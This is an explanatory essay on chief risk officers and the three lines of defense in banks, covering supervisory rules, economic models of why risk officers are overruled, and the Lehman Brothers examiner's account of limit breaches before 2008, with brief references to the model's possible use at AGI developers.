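# Chief risk officers and the three lines of defense in banks, and what the model would secure at an AGI developer

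## How banks separate risk-taking, risk oversight and audit

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, an arrangement that bankers and regulators call the three lines of defense. The first line is the traders, lending officers and others who take risks in running the bank's businesses. The second line oversees and challenges them. Its head is the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive in charge of overseeing risk across the whole bank. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

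The model has spread well beyond banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind could adopt it. Both aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The model's roles are easiest to see in banks, where supervisors (public authorities that examine banks and can order changes) have defined each one in detail.

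### Why a bank needs the division

Banks borrow most of what they invest. A bank with $100 billion of loans and securities might have funded $95 billion of them with deposits and other borrowing, and $5 billion with its owners' money, which is its capital. If the assets lose 2 percent of their value, the bank still owes its lenders $95 billion, so the $2 billion loss reduces its capital by 40 percent. A 5 percent loss leaves no capital, and the lenders or the deposit insurer bear any further loss. A manufacturer that had financed half its assets with its owners' money would have to lose half its assets' value before its capital was gone.

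The same arithmetic makes risk attractive in ordinary years. An extra 1 percent earned on the assets comes to $1 billion, a fifth of the owners' capital. A trading desk that can earn some of that has good commercial reasons to want a bigger position, and it sees only its own positions. Thirty desks may each hold a modest amount of debt that depends on office rents, and only someone who adds their positions together will notice that a fall in rents would hit them all at once.

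The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which supervisors from many countries agree common standards, sets out how boards and managers should run a bank in its current guideline, *Corporate governance* (2026). The guideline ranks shareholders' interests below those of depositors, particularly at retail banks. National authorities decide how much of it to make legally binding.

### Who belongs to each line

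First-line staff decide which loans to make and which securities to buy, within limits set at a higher level. They remain accountable for those risks and report through the heads of their businesses to the chief executive (CEO). Balbir Bakhshi, then head of non-financial risk management at Deutsche Bank, told the trade publication Risk.net that the first line also includes the IT and operations staff who support the revenue-earning desks, and so most of a bank's headcount. His remarks appear in *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trouble banks have had applying the model.

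The second line contains the risk management function, led by the CRO, and usually the compliance function, which monitors whether the bank obeys laws and its own policies. Risk staff, who earn no revenue for the bank, measure its exposures independently of the desks, compare them with the limits, and report to senior management and the board. Some banks rotate people between trading and risk jobs so that each side understands the other. The Basel Committee accepts this as long as nobody oversees an activity they used to run.

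Much of the CRO's work starts from the bank's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed the bank may take. Risk appetite must stay within what the Committee calls risk capacity, the most risk the bank could bear given its capital, controls and regulatory constraints. The board sets out its risk appetite in writing, with figures relative to earnings, capital and liquidity, and statements about matters such as reputation and money laundering. The CRO helps the board write this document and then turns it into risk limits, numerical caps on particular exposures that apply to a business, a legal entity or a type of risk. The CRO also makes sure the bank's risk models and staff are adequate, and takes part in decisions on strategy, capital, new products and the design of pay. At large, internationally active banks, the CRO should not also serve as chief financial officer,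 chief operating officer or chief auditor.

The boundary between the first and second lines is not fully settled. According to *The three lines of defence*, HSBC stopped sorting people by division and defined five roles by activity. Risk owners, control owners and business risk control managers are in the first line, while risk stewards and operational risk officers are in the second. The placement of compliance staff also varies. The bank lobby group IIF (2020) pointed out to the Basel Committee that American banks count legal and compliance staff as second line, whereas a draft from the Committee had put them with the business units. In its guideline on operational risk, published by the BIS, the Committee asks banks to document which duties belong to which line when a unit does both kinds of work.

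Internal auditors test whether the controls, the risk function and the reports to the board work as they should, and they take no part in designing or operating any of them. In its 2020 position paper on the three lines model, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, says that auditors should not give assurance on an activity they have recently run themselves, and that a qualified outsider should do it instead.

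### The board, outside auditors and supervisors

The board oversees all three lines. It approves the risk appetite, selects the CEO and supervises the heads of the control functions. At systemically important banks, it divides oversight between a risk committee and an audit committee. The risk committee advises the board on risk appetite, oversees the CRO, and receives regular reports on exposures, limit breaches and plans for dealing with them. The audit committee oversees the internal and external auditors and makes sure managers correct the problems they find. Under the Basel Committee's scheme, the audit committee contains only independent or non-executive directors, while the risk committee needs only an independent majority. Each committee's chair must be an independent director who doesn't chair the board or any other committee.

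The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) says that outside auditors and supervisors can be counted as additional lines, but that they generally gather less extensive information about risk than the bank's own staff do. Supervisors partly make up for this with powers that nobody inside the bank has. They should meet regularly with the CRO and the head of internal audit, and they should be able to force a bank to change its practices, its managers or even its board members. A supervisor who knows what to ask will therefore still raise an issue after the CRO has lost the argument inside the bank.

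### One large trade through the system

Suppose the board of the $100 billion bank has decided that the bank should lose no more than $1 billion, a fifth of its capital, in a severe recession. The CRO divides that limit among the businesses and allows the corporate bond desk to lose up to $150 million. The bonds the desk already owns would lose $90 million in that recession. A seller now offers the desk $1 billion of bonds from property companies at a price that looks good.

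The desk writes a proposal covering the expected profit, how long it plans to hold the bonds and how it would exit the position. Because the deal is large, it also goes through a separate approval process. The Basel Committee asks that this process include a "full and frank assessment" of the risks under several scenarios.

Risk staff then estimate the loss with their own model and prices. They conclude that the new bonds would fall by 10 percent in the recession, which adds $100 million to the existing $90 million and puts the desk $40 million over its limit. The desk thinks 6 percent is realistic, which would bring the total to exactly the $150 million limit, with no breach. Whether the desk is over its limit therefore depends on whose estimate the bank uses, and a desk that could choose the model could avoid the limit whenever it wanted.

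The bank uses the risk unit's number, and the excess is reported to the head of trading and the CRO. It would be reported in the same way if the desk had bought nothing and a change in the market had pushed its existing bonds over the limit. Banks should decide in advance what happens after a breach, including who is told, when the board is notified, and what discipline follows if someone took excessive risk.

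The CRO has three options. She can object until the desk cuts the purchase to $600 million, which brings the estimated loss back to the limit. She can ask for a hedge, a second position that gains value when the bonds lose it. Or she can approve a temporary exception, say for 30 days while the desk sells some of the bonds. Her staff would then watch the position and report the exception to the board if it is material. If the head of trading does not accept her decision, the dispute goes to the CEO. A CRO with direct access to the board risk committee can also take it there, even if the CEO objects.

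Some months later, internal auditors draw a sample of limit breaches that includes this one. They check whether the risk unit used its own prices and an approved model, whether the report went out on time, whether the person who signed the exception had the authority to do so, and whether the desk was back under its limit by the end of the 30 days. They also check that the exception appeared in the board papers. They count a missing signature as a failure even if the bonds made a profit. They report their findings to the audit committee.

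### Taking independence apart

The outcome in that example depends on whether the CRO is independent enough to object. Risk officers and auditors are independent to the extent that the people they scrutinize do not control their jobs, pay, budgets or information. An outsider could check each part of this definition against contracts, minutes and organization charts. The table lists what the Basel Committee asks for on each part, except for the entries on the audit budget and auditors' authority, which come from the IIA's 2020 paper.

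| Part | Chief risk officer | Head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The board or its risk committee approves both. The bank discloses a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor. | The board or its audit committee selects and, if necessary, dismisses the officer. The same disclosure applies. |
| Reporting line | Directly to the board or its risk committee, with the option of meeting without executive directors | Primarily to the board or its audit committee, without interference from management |
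| Pay | The board or its risk committee approves it. Business lines have no say in the pay of the risk staff who oversee them. | The board approves it. Business lines have no say in the pay of audit staff. |
| Budget | The board or its risk committee approves it. | The board approves the audit plan and provides the resources for it. |
| Access to information | All necessary information, and access to every business line that could create material risk | Full and unconditional access to records, including the minutes of decision-making bodies |
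| Authority to stop a transaction | No general veto. Risk staff may "in some cases" direct a business to reduce or hedge a risk. | None. Auditors make no management decisions. |

A bank can satisfy one row of the table and fail the next. For example, a CRO whom only the board can dismiss still has an incomplete view of risk if the trading desks supply the prices her staff use. The board must select the head of audit but only has to approve the CRO, so the CEO could choose the candidate. The duty of disclosure covers removal, so it may not apply if a CRO resigns because colleagues have made the job unbearable.

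None of these rows fully covers stature, meaning the rank, pay, access and authority that make others in the firm heed a risk officer. The Basel Committee says the risk function needs stature as well as independence. Without it, colleagues can ignore a risk officer even if her contract fully protects her.

The two bodies also disagree over how independent a CRO can be. The Basel Committee defines risk management, compliance and internal audit as functions with a responsibility "independent from management". The IIA holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they help managers reach decisions by supporting and challenging them. The IIA speaks for auditors and has an interest in presenting audit as the only fully independent line, but its argument is a good one. The CRO in the example helped decide what happened to the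 bond purchase, so she cannot later give the board a detached view of whether that decision was sound.

### Advising, challenging and vetoing

The word "oversight" is often used for three different powers. An adviser gives an opinion, which the trading desk may ignore without saying why. A challenger can raise an objection that the desk has to answer. The disagreement goes on record, and if the two sides cannot settle it, it moves up a level. An officer with a veto can stop the trade.

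The Basel Committee mostly asks the second line to challenge decisions. Risk staff should be "influencing and, when necessary, challenging" those that create material risk. The Committee mentions a veto only in a footnote about CROs who sit on the committee that approves loans. A CRO who has voted for a loan will find it awkward to criticize it a year later, so some banks have found it better to let the CRO block loans but not approve them. The Central Bank of Bahrain has made a version of this binding by forbidding CROs any approval authority related to business lines.

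The strength of a CRO's veto depends on who can overturn it. If the CEO can do so alone, the CRO can block the trading desk but is closer to advising the CEO. If only the board risk committee can overturn it, the CEO has to argue the case to directors with the CRO present. The Basel Committee lets each bank decide who has this power.

### Where the model came from

Schuett calls the origins of the three lines model opaque and mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. He guesses that it took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s, and he names three early documents.

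The Basel Committee's *Enhancing Corporate Governance for Banking Organisations* (1999), the oldest of these documents, listed four forms of oversight that any bank should have: by the board, by people not involved in running the businesses day to day, by direct line supervision within each business, and by independent risk management and audit functions. This list is close to the later three lines model, but it groups risk management and audit together.

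Schuett offers two candidates for the first explicit mention of the three lines of defense, both from 2003: a report by the UK Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and a paper by Roman Kräussl. The FSA report is probably its review that year of how financial firms managed operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, systems and people. The review drew on 22 firms, according to Risk.net's *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA*. The more advanced firms often had a separate operational risk function, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes op risk review*. Such a function is at least the beginnings of a second line.

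For some years, the three lines of defense model was mainly associated with operational risk. Regulators paid it far more attention after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and it was one of the core recommendations in the Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk. By 2015, the Committee had also included it in its *Corporate governance principles for banks*, which cover every kind of risk a bank runs.

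The Institute of Internal Auditors gave the model its best-known form in a 2013 paper, which sorted functions into those that own and manage risks, those that oversee them and those that provide independent assurance. It recommended the model to organizations of any size and said that risk management is normally strongest with "three separate and clearly identified lines of defense". Small firms could combine lines in exceptional situations if they told the board.

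In July 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped "of Defense" from its name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). The revision gave the board defined roles within the model, whereas the 2013 paper had treated it as a party that the lines serve. The lines became roles rather than departments, and they all operate at the same time rather than in sequence. An update in September 2024 only aligned the paper with the glossary of new audit standards.

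The largest change in the revised text is that a firm may combine first- and second-line roles, and even one person may hold both. The IIA notes that regulated financial institutions often face stricter statutory requirements, and the Basel Committee still requires banks to have a risk function independent of the business. A company outside banking can therefore comply fully with the current three lines model even if the person who runs a product also oversees its risks.

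## Theory: why a bank needs an independent risk officer and why it overrules one

The case for an independent risk officer starts from the way banks pay the people who take risks. Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008), in *Rethinking Capital Regulation*, point out that over a few years it is very hard to tell a skilled trader from one who is being paid for taking a risk that has not yet caused a loss. Their example is a trader who sells insurance against rare events. He collects premiums every year and almost never has to pay out, so if his bonus depends on this year's income, he will want to sell a lot of this insurance. A bank that paid him less might lose him to a competitor.

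### A bad bet that looks good for years

Suppose a position earns $10 million in a year with probability 0.95 and loses $300 million with probability 0.05. Its expected loss is $5.5 million a year (0.05 × 300 − 0.95 × 10). The bank pays the trader 10 percent of any gain and takes nothing back after a loss, so his expected bonus is $950,000 a year (0.95 × $1 million). If he doubles the position, he doubles both his expected bonus and the bank's expected loss. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, likens this kind of pay to an option, because the trader shares in the profits but not the losses.

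A risk officer who objects to the position is right, but she will probably look wrong for a long time. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. After five such years, the desk has made $50 million, the trader has collected $5 million, and the officer has warned five times of a loss that hasn't happened. Kashyap and colleagues expect risk managers to become "increasingly powerless" as a lucky run continues, and perhaps to have the least influence when the bank is in the most danger.

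Five good years are weak evidence against her. Suppose the trader puts the chance of the loss at 1 percent, and the directors start out thinking that he and the officer are equally likely to be right. Five good years have a probability of 0.95 on his estimate and 0.77 on hers, so the directors should lower their confidence in her only from 50 percent to about 45 percent. The position breaks even when the chance of loss is about 3.2 percent, so the bank should hold it if he is right but not if she is.

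Nobody can settle that disagreement with data if the loss has never happened. Kashyap and colleagues write that without an agreed model, risk managers have to impose crude, seemingly subjective limits on what seem to be the bank's most profitable employees. Stulz gives the example of house prices before 2007. No housing downturn on record had happened with so many securitized subprime mortgages outstanding, and a bank had no obvious reason to trust a risk manager's guess over that of its real estate experts. Once estimates become subjective, he writes, risk management easily gets caught up in the firm's internal politics.

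Standard risk measures can make the officer's position worse. Banks widely use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. Stulz imagines a bank with a daily VaR of $100 million at the 1 percent level. Over 100 days, it loses more than $100 million only once, but on that day it loses $10 billion. Its risk management would look excellent under statistical tests that count how often losses exceed VaR.

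### Who pays for the rare loss

The incentive of a bank's owners to stop such a trade depends on how much of the loss they would bear. Suppose the bank has $100 million of capital. A $300 million loss wipes that out, and depositors, other lenders or the deposit insurer bear the remaining $200 million. Each year, before the trader's bonus, the owners can expect to gain $4.5 million (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), while those who bear the rest of the loss can expect to lose $10 million (0.05 × 200).

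Uninsured lenders who understood the position would ask for about $10.5 million of extra interest in each good year. That is more than the position earns, so the owners would want to get rid of it. Insured depositors and lenders who expect the government to rescue the bank have no reason to ask for more. Kashyap and colleagues present this deposit insurance problem as part of the traditional case for capital requirements, but their preferred explanation of the crisis is that incentives and risk controls broke down inside the banks.

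In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli combine the two arguments. Drawing on work by Acharya and colleagues, they argue that deposit insurance and expected bailouts weaken discipline from lenders, while large banks' size protects them from takeovers and activist shareholders. Outsiders also find it hard to tell skill from tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. A bank may therefore need a strong and independent risk function of its own.

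However, an officer who serves the shareholders has a reason to stop trades that hurt them, but not the position above, which benefits them at the expense of lenders and the insurer. *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* (Stulz, 2014) concludes that better governance can make a bank both more valuable and riskier, because shareholders need not care about the damage its failure would do to the rest of the financial system. Independence from the trading desk therefore protects the public only to the extent that the board or the law requires the officer to consider losses outside the bank.

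Kashyap and colleagues note that boards judge chief executives partly on their banks' earnings relative to other banks, so when a few banks report high returns, the heads of the others may take excessive risks to keep up. The best-known example they cite is Chuck Prince of Citigroup, who explained why his bank was still financing buyouts by saying that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

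Yet some executives who took large risks also had a lot to lose. Jim Cayne, the chief executive of Bear Stearns, lost more than $425 million on his shares in the month before he sold them in March 2008. Kashyap and colleagues doubt that a bigger stake would have led to a better outcome. Some executives may have misjudged the danger. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* attributes overlooked risks to psychological and sociological biases within organizations, and such biases could lead a chief executive to dismiss a warning even if his pay gave him reason to heed it.

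### When overruling the officer is the right decision

A bank can be right to ignore a warning and still suffer a large loss. Stulz makes this argument with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that lost more than 70 percent of its capital in 1998. Suppose its managers had known at the start of the year that their trades had a 99 percent chance of earning 25 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing 70 percent. The expected return would have been 24.05 percent. If they took the bet and lost, their risk managers would still have done a perfect job.

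Stulz assigns the decision to take a known risk to the board and top management. He says risk managers fail when they mismeasure a known risk, leave a risk out, don't inform top management, don't monitor or manage risks, or use the wrong metrics. None of these failures has occurred if a chief executive hears an accurate warning and takes the risk anyway. For Kashyap and colleagues, it would still matter whether he took it because the trade was good for the bank or because he was under pressure to report profits.

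Stulz also argues that if the true chance of the loss had been 25 percent, which would have cut the expected return to 1.25 percent, nobody could learn this from the single loss of 1998. That is too strong, because the loss would be 25 times as likely at a 25 percent chance as at the estimated 1 percent. The loss is therefore a good reason to suspect the estimate. He is right, though, that the size of a loss cannot settle whether the estimate was sound. An investigator has to find out what information people had when they made the decision and how they used it.

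### How large bonuses can defeat a veto

In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model a risk officer who can veto any trade and cannot be overruled, a power most banks do not give their risk officers. They ask when this veto is enough to make a trader choose well.

The trader picks one of two assets. Each pays off in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. Both have the same average value, but asset 1 is riskier, with a larger gain and a larger loss. The trader gets a bigger bonus from asset 1's gain and nothing from a loss on either asset, so he leans toward asset 1. Before he chooses, he and the officer see the same signal about which asset will pay off, and it is right more than half the time.

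The officer then learns how much it would cost to tie up the bank's capital in the trade, and approves the trade if her expected reward exceeds that cost. Her reward also depends on the asset's success, but not necessarily in the way the trader's does. The trader knows that she is less likely to approve an asset that the signal counts against. When the signal favors the safer asset 2, he chooses it only if

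*q* × *F*(*q h*₂) × *g*₂ > (1 − *q*) × *F*((1 − *q*) *h*₁) × *g*₁.

Here *q* is the probability that the signal is right, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the trader's rewards if asset 1 or 2 succeeds, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the officer's. *F* gives the probability that the cost of capital is below a given amount. Each side is the probability that the asset succeeds, times the probability that the officer approves it, times the trader's reward.

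Suppose the signal favors asset 2 and is right 70 percent of the time, the officer's reward is 1 whichever asset succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She approves asset 2 with probability 0.7 and asset 1 with probability 0.3. The trader collects a bonus with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if he follows the signal and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if he goes against it. He will gamble on asset 1 only if its bonus is more than 5.4 times as large as asset 2's. If the bank approved everything, he would do so once the bonus was more than 2.3 times as large.

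The officer's protection is therefore real but limited, and several things reduce it:

- **Larger bonuses for large gains.** A trader who would get six times as much from asset 1 gambles on it despite the veto.
- **Bonuses for the officer.** If asset 1's success pays her twice as much as asset 2's, she approves it more readily, and the trader will gamble once his own bonus is 2.7 times as large.
- **Riskier assets.** When asset 1's gains and losses both grow while its average value stays the same, its bonus grows too. The veto can fail even if the officer's own pay is flat.
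- **Poorer information.** With a signal that is right only 60 percent of the time, the trader gambles at 2.25 times.

In Landier and colleagues' model, the trader can also win the officer over by offering her something in return for approval, such as a lucrative career on the trading desk. If asset 2's bonus in the example is also worth 1, the trader gambles once asset 1's bonus is worth about 3.7, down from 5.4, because he can share part of the larger bonus with her. He can offer more when he stands to gain more relative to her.

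A bank could prevent all this by charging more for capital when the signal about an asset is unfavorable. In the model, a high enough charge always leads the trader to choose well. But the charge works poorly when information is weak, or when the bank bases it on market prices while the market price of risk is low. Traders are also most likely to build up dangerous positions cheaply at such times.

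The model takes everyone's pay as given and leaves out the chief executive, so it cannot explain why a bank would choose such pay or override a veto. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the pay to competition for traders and the override to pressure for profits.

### When competition leaves no time for checks

*Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models many firms competing for the same trading opportunity, which disappears once enough of them have traded. Each firm maximizes its total value and bears its own losses, so none has bad incentives.

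Each firm finds the opportunity after a random search time. The profit from the trade is a base amount that is the same for every firm, plus or minus an amount that depends on how well the trade fits the firm's existing risks. Before searching, each firm decides whether to use a risk check, which takes a fixed amount of time and blocks every trade that fits badly. "Hasty" firms trade as soon as they find the opportunity, and "deliberate" firms check first.

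Suppose the trade earns a firm $7 million if it fits, which happens 80 percent of the time, and loses $18 million if it doesn't. The average profit is $2 million without a check and $5.6 million with one, because the check lets the firm avoid bad trades. Firms take 10 days on average to find the opportunity, the check takes 5 days, and there is room for 40 percent of the firms to trade. Checking is the better choice only if the firm expects the opportunity to last more than about 7 days.

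How long it lasts depends on what the other firms do:

| | Every firm checks | No firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| How long the opportunity lasts | About 12 days | About 5 days |
| Expected profit per firm | $2.8 million | $0.8 million |
| What a firm would expect if it alone did the opposite | $1.4 million | $0.06 million |

Either outcome can persist because no firm gains by changing its policy alone. If no firm checks, they all earn less than if they all did, but a firm that started checking alone would almost always finish too late. Bouvard and Lee call this a race to the bottom.

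Adding a little uncertainty about the trade's common profit shows which outcome to expect. When this uncertainty is very small, firms skip the check if the profit is above a threshold and use it if the profit is below. The threshold is higher for more volatile trades and for trades with rarer but larger losses, which encourages checking. Stiffer competition and checks that are slow relative to the search lower the threshold. Time pressure also makes firms respond less to risk. In the extreme case, only market conditions matter, and firms check in busts but not in booms. Faster risk systems may not help if trading speeds up as well.

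Higher capital requirements would not solve this problem, because firms would still race each other. Bouvard and Lee favor mandatory standards for risk checks, which would bind every firm. They suggest that similar models could describe patent races. Competition among AI developers raises a related question.

Bouvard and Lee's result depends on who benefits when a careless firm fails. If competitors take over its business, a firm may gain by staying careful while the others rush, and the race weakens. Their result also applies less clearly to positions built up slowly. Surveys they cite found that large US banks needed 2 to 15 hours to calculate VaR for a typical trading portfolio, and several months for a full stress test. Those delays matter for a trade that disappears within days, but they are a less convincing explanation for mortgage positions that banks accumulated over years, when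 risk staff could have examined the earlier purchases while the desk was still buying. Bouvard and Lee reply that later checks leave a firm exposed in the meantime, and that the main decision is whether to build the systems for checking at all.

### The trade-off between distance and knowledge

Landier and colleagues assume that the trader and the risk officer see the same signal, so the officer loses no information by keeping her distance from the trader. In practice, she gets much of what she knows from the people she oversees. In a 2014 paper, Stulz warns that traders who see risk managers as police will withhold information from them, and that risk managers may then learn about new risks and flaws in models too late.

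For this reason Stulz objects to treating a risk officer like an auditor, who only verifies. Risk managers can prevent a profitable trade, but they can also help the desk find a safer way to make it, which requires them to understand what the desk is trying to achieve.

Risk managers who work closely with the desk may hope to join it one day, even if their reporting line is entirely separate. That hope leaves them open to the kind of career offer that Landier and colleagues describe. The job rotation that the Basel Committee accepts may therefore give risk staff a reason to stay on good terms with a future employer.

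Stulz argues that formal rules alone cannot find the right balance. If the business line has a say in a risk manager's evaluation, it can punish her for being difficult, but in a bank that takes risk seriously, this can also encourage the two sides to work together. He cites field research on two banks that might look alike on the usual formal measures, though risk managers at one helped shape important decisions and those at the other had no influence.

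### Risk officers without power

Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors and give them no real power, while trading desks and executives continue to control the bank's exposure. The bank would then have an independent officer on its organization chart but take the same risks as before.

They also allow for capable officers who still make no difference. Traders may change the bank's exposures faster than any risk team can follow, or their bonuses may be so large that no officer can restrain them. These banks would be hard to tell apart from the outside, but they would need different remedies. A board could give a powerless officer more authority, but where the officer already has a veto, it might need to change how it pays traders.

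### What each account predicts

| Account | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Strong risk officers restrain traders | A bank's tail risk falls after it strengthens its risk function, with its business and market conditions held constant. |
| Large bonuses defeat the officer | The officer makes less difference where traders' pay rises more steeply with gains, where assets are riskier, and where risk staff share in the profits or hope for trading jobs. |
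| Competition leaves no time for checks | Many firms weaken their checks together in booms and fast markets, even if their owners bear all the losses. |
| Banks appoint officers to satisfy supervisors | Titles and reporting lines change, but tail risk stays the same. |
| Leaders knowingly accept the risk | Board papers contain a sound estimate of the exposure, and the directors approved it. |

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same bank. Simply comparing banks that have strong risk officers with banks that have weak ones would be misleading, because banks choose their own officers. Under what Ellul and Yerramilli call the business model channel, a cautious bank both takes few risks and builds a strong risk function, so the two would be correlated even if the officer never stopped a trade. Under the hedging channel, banks that plan to take large risks invest more in controlling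 them, which could make it look as if strong officers increase risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli suggest watching what banks do after an unexpected large loss. A bank that chooses its risks and controls deliberately should respond by tightening controls, cutting exposures or both. A bank with a fixed risk culture will change slowly or not at all. This can help distinguish the effect of deliberate choice from that of culture, but it doesn't show whether the risk officer herself reduces risk.

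Rules that force banks to appoint a strong risk officer offer a better test because they also reach banks that didn't want one. Compared with banks that already had a strong officer, tail risk at those banks should fall if officers restrain traders and stay the same if the appointments are only for show. But governments tend to introduce such rules after a crisis, along with higher capital requirements and closer supervision, which may reduce risk on their own.

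## Case reports: how risk officers were sidelined before 2008

Investigators can use a bank's emails to find out who objected to a position, whom they told, and what happened to the objection. The most detailed record of this kind concerns Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The bankruptcy court ordered an independent examination, which drew on more than 250 interviews and about 35 million pages of documents. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) begins its account with a change of strategy in 2006.

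### Lehman Brothers: the limits give way

Until then, Lehman had mostly made or bought loans in order to sell them, which its staff called the "moving" business. Its top executives now decided to put more of the firm's own money into the "storage" business, which meant holding commercial property, private equity stakes and leveraged loans (loans to heavily indebted companies, often to pay for a buyout). All of these would be hard to sell in a downturn. In March 2006, David Goldfarb, a senior executive, presented annual growth targets of 13 percent for revenue and 15 percent for the balance sheet, capital and risk appetite.

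Lehman had about 450 risk professionals, but they did not answer to an independent head. Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line. Judging by his title, that head was probably Goldfarb, who ran strategic partnerships, principal investing (investing the firm's own money) and risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the large US investment banks, required the risk function to be independent.

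Every day, Lehman's risk staff estimated how much the firm could lose from market moves, defaults and other events, and compared the total with a firm-wide limit. The limit was the amount the firm could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. The formula for the limit allowed more risk when executives expected more revenue, so the limit tended to rise in good years, when Kashyap and colleagues expect risk managers to have the least influence anyway.

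At the end of 2006 Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's CRO, argued for raising the limit from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion, an increase of 13 to 17 percent. Lehman raised it by 43 percent, to $3.3 billion, apparently as a compromise with other senior managers. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and Valukas found that the old method would have given a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

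Antoncic lost a second argument at about the same time. Lehman had capped both the amount it could lend in any single leveraged loan deal and the amount it could expect to lose if the deal went wrong. Its caps were lower than its competitors' because it had less capital, so it had to turn down or limit its part in some big deals. In late 2006 its executives decided to stop enforcing the caps. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the business that made the loans, wanted to keep them, but chief executive Richard Fuld, president Joseph Gregory, and head of investment banking Hugh McGee overruled them.

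By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded its $250 million cap on losses, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it had committed about $10 billion more than the caps allowed. That summer, when executives began to worry about whether they could fund these commitments, one of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

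Kirk's objection is surprising because theories of risk oversight usually assume that the trader wants to do the deal and the risk officer doesn't. At Lehman, several heads of the fixed income division, which would hold the loans, opposed many of them as too risky for what they earned. Kentaro Umezaki, the division's head of strategy, explained that the investment bankers who brought in the deals got credit for half of the income and carried none of the risk. But Fuld thought the division was complaining because it got only half the income, and he called its objections an "intramural P+L grab", a fight over who got credit for the profit.

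Antoncic recalled telling Goldfarb and Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the committee that reviewed leveraged loans, that the total exposure was getting too large. Berkenfeld replied that he liked all of the deals. She told him he could like one or another of them, but not all of them at once.

### Archstone

In late May 2007, Lehman and the property company Tishman Speyer agreed to buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman promised $250 million of permanent investment, up to $8.5 billion of loans, and about $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake it planned to resell within months. Two committees of senior managers considered the deal several times and made the real estate group find a partner to share it. But the risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input. He found no sign that anyone had systematically worked out beforehand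 how the deal would affect the firm-wide risk limit, though it was large enough to make a breach obvious.

The breach did not appear in the daily figures for almost three months. Lehman normally counted a deal as soon as it committed to it, but the risk staff left out the bridge equity while they kept getting estimates for it that they thought unreasonable. Antoncic said she hadn't known about the omission and "hit the roof" when she found out.

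When the staff included Archstone in the risk calculation in August, they saw that Lehman had been over its limit for some time. On September 7, Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion. Ten days earlier, Antoncic had written that whether to raise it was still undecided, because revenue was likely to slow in the fourth quarter. Under Lehman's own formula, lower revenue should have reduced the amount of risk the firm could take. In October, the SEC's staff learned that the firm was more than 20 percent over the new limit. Lehman ended the breach by raising the limit again, to $4 billion.

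Lehman and its partners had meanwhile resold only $71 million of the $4.6 billion of bridge equity in the Archstone deal. Valukas told Congress that Lehman would not have bought Archstone if it had kept to its risk limits, and that the purchase helped bring Lehman close to failure.

### What the stress tests left out

Lehman ran monthly stress tests, which estimate the losses in a severe but plausible crisis. They covered stocks, bonds and other assets that Lehman traded, but not its commercial property or private equity. The omission made little difference when the tests began in about 2005, because those holdings were small. As the holdings grew, the risk managers discussed including them, and internal audit urged the firm in a February 2007 draft report to address its main risks, including illiquidity and concentration. Lehman took no significant step until 2008. Until late 2007 the tests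 also omitted leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently by mistake.

Trial versions of the tests in 2008 included the property and private equity positions that the regular tests excluded. One showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those positions. In another, they accounted for $10.9 billion of $13.4 billion. According to Valukas, nobody passed these results on to senior management.

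His statement to Congress that Lehman's models "accurately calculated risk" is too generous if about four-fifths of the loss in a crisis would have come from assets outside the stress tests. The limits gave a timely warning that Lehman was taking too much risk by its own standards, but they did not show how much it could lose in a crisis.

### What the board knew, and who lost their jobs

In January 2007 Lehman's directors heard about the large increase in the firm-wide limit and agreed that the firm had to take more risk to compete. All of them told Valukas that they had supported the strategy at the time, so they can't be described simply as victims of their managers. He could not determine whether executives presented the limit to the board for approval or only for information.

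The board knew less about the breaches. At the June 19, 2007 board meeting, the chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, reported that Lehman had used an average of $2.6 billion of its $3.3 billion limit that quarter. By then, the daily reports showed the firm almost at the limit, even excluding Archstone. The directors learned only on October 15 that the firm had been over the limit for more than four months. No one told them that executives had stopped enforcing the caps on single deals, either. Directors later said they would have liked to know more about such matters if they were serious and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted.

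Lehman's leaders chose to take more risk, which Stulz thinks leaders are entitled to do. But they had no sound estimate of the possible loss, and the directors approved the strategy without seeing one.

Lehman had told the SEC that its limit could not be exceeded "under any circumstances". When SEC staff found out about the breaches, they asked only whether the right managers knew. Risk staff who had lost the argument within the firm therefore got no help from the SEC.

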